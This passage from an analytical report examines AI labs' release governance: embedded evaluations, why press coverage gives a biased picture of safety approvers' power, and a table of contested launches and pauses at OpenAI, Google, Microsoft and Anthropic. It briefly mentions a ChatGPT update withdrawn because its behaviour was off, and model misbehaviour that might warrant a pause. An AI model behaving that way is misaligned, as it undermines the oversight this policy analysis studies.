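Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it does not keep Altman's promise. Two months before the pilot began, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. Under the published terms, OpenAI's executives and directors decide how much influence the findings have.

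### Why reported cases are a biased sample

Reporters hear about only a small, unrepresentative share of disagreements over releases. Suppose an approver objects to 20 launches. In 16 cases the product team fixes the problem or drops the feature, and nobody outside the company learns of it. In the other four the chief executive launches anyway, and an angry employee tells a reporter about two of them. Someone relying on press reports would know of two objections, both overruled, and might conclude that the approver is powerless, even though 80% of the approver's objections succeeded.

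Public reports can also make a safety process look stronger than it is. If an approver never objects, there are no disputes to leak. If the chief executive then delays a model for reasons of reputation or cost, the announcement will look like evidence that the safety process works. OpenAI's and Anthropic's restraint in 2026 may not show that their processes worked, because in each case the chief executive may already have wanted to hold back.

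The absence of a pause is ambiguous evidence of a developer's willingness to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, after OpenAI's announcement in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. That may be true, but a company less willing to stop could make the same argument.

The sample is also heavily weighted towards OpenAI, which is the best-known developer, has had several public quarrels among its leaders, and has many former employees willing to talk. It has also published more than most developers about its own mistakes. Much less has come out about Meta or xAI, so the number of cases is not evidence that objections fare worse at OpenAI than at those companies.

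A single case could still be informative if the chief executive was on record as wanting the launch, the approver was on record as refusing, and the model stayed unreleased for a reason other than a regulator or a shortage of computing power. No case in the table meets all three conditions.

| Decision | Who held formal authority | What approvers or safety staff advised | What happened | Main source |
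|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Joint Deployment Safety Board | Nothing beforehand, because Microsoft did not ask | The test went ahead, and the board approved it later | Named former employee, then confirmed by Microsoft |
| Google's Bard, March 2023 | Senior leaders | Two reviewers advised against release | Google launched it as an experiment | Anonymous staff, disputed by a named manager |
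| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's leadership, subject to the board | Staff wanted more time, but early results favoured release | OpenAI launched on schedule | Anonymous staff, partly disputed by OpenAI |
| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Not disclosed | Some testers felt that its behaviour was off | OpenAI launched it and withdrew it within days | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's chief executive and RSO | Staff could not rule out a dangerous level of capability | Anthropic released it with stronger protections | Anthropic and its named RSO |
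| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive and RSO for Risk Reports, and the RSO for "relevant" deployments | Not disclosed | Anthropic limited access to selected organisations | Anthropic |
| Work on Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI's chief executive, subject to the board | Tests and experts could not rule out Critical capability | OpenAI paused some work, then released the model within five weeks | OpenAI |
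| OpenAI's training pauses, summer and September 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI resumed after tightening security | OpenAI |
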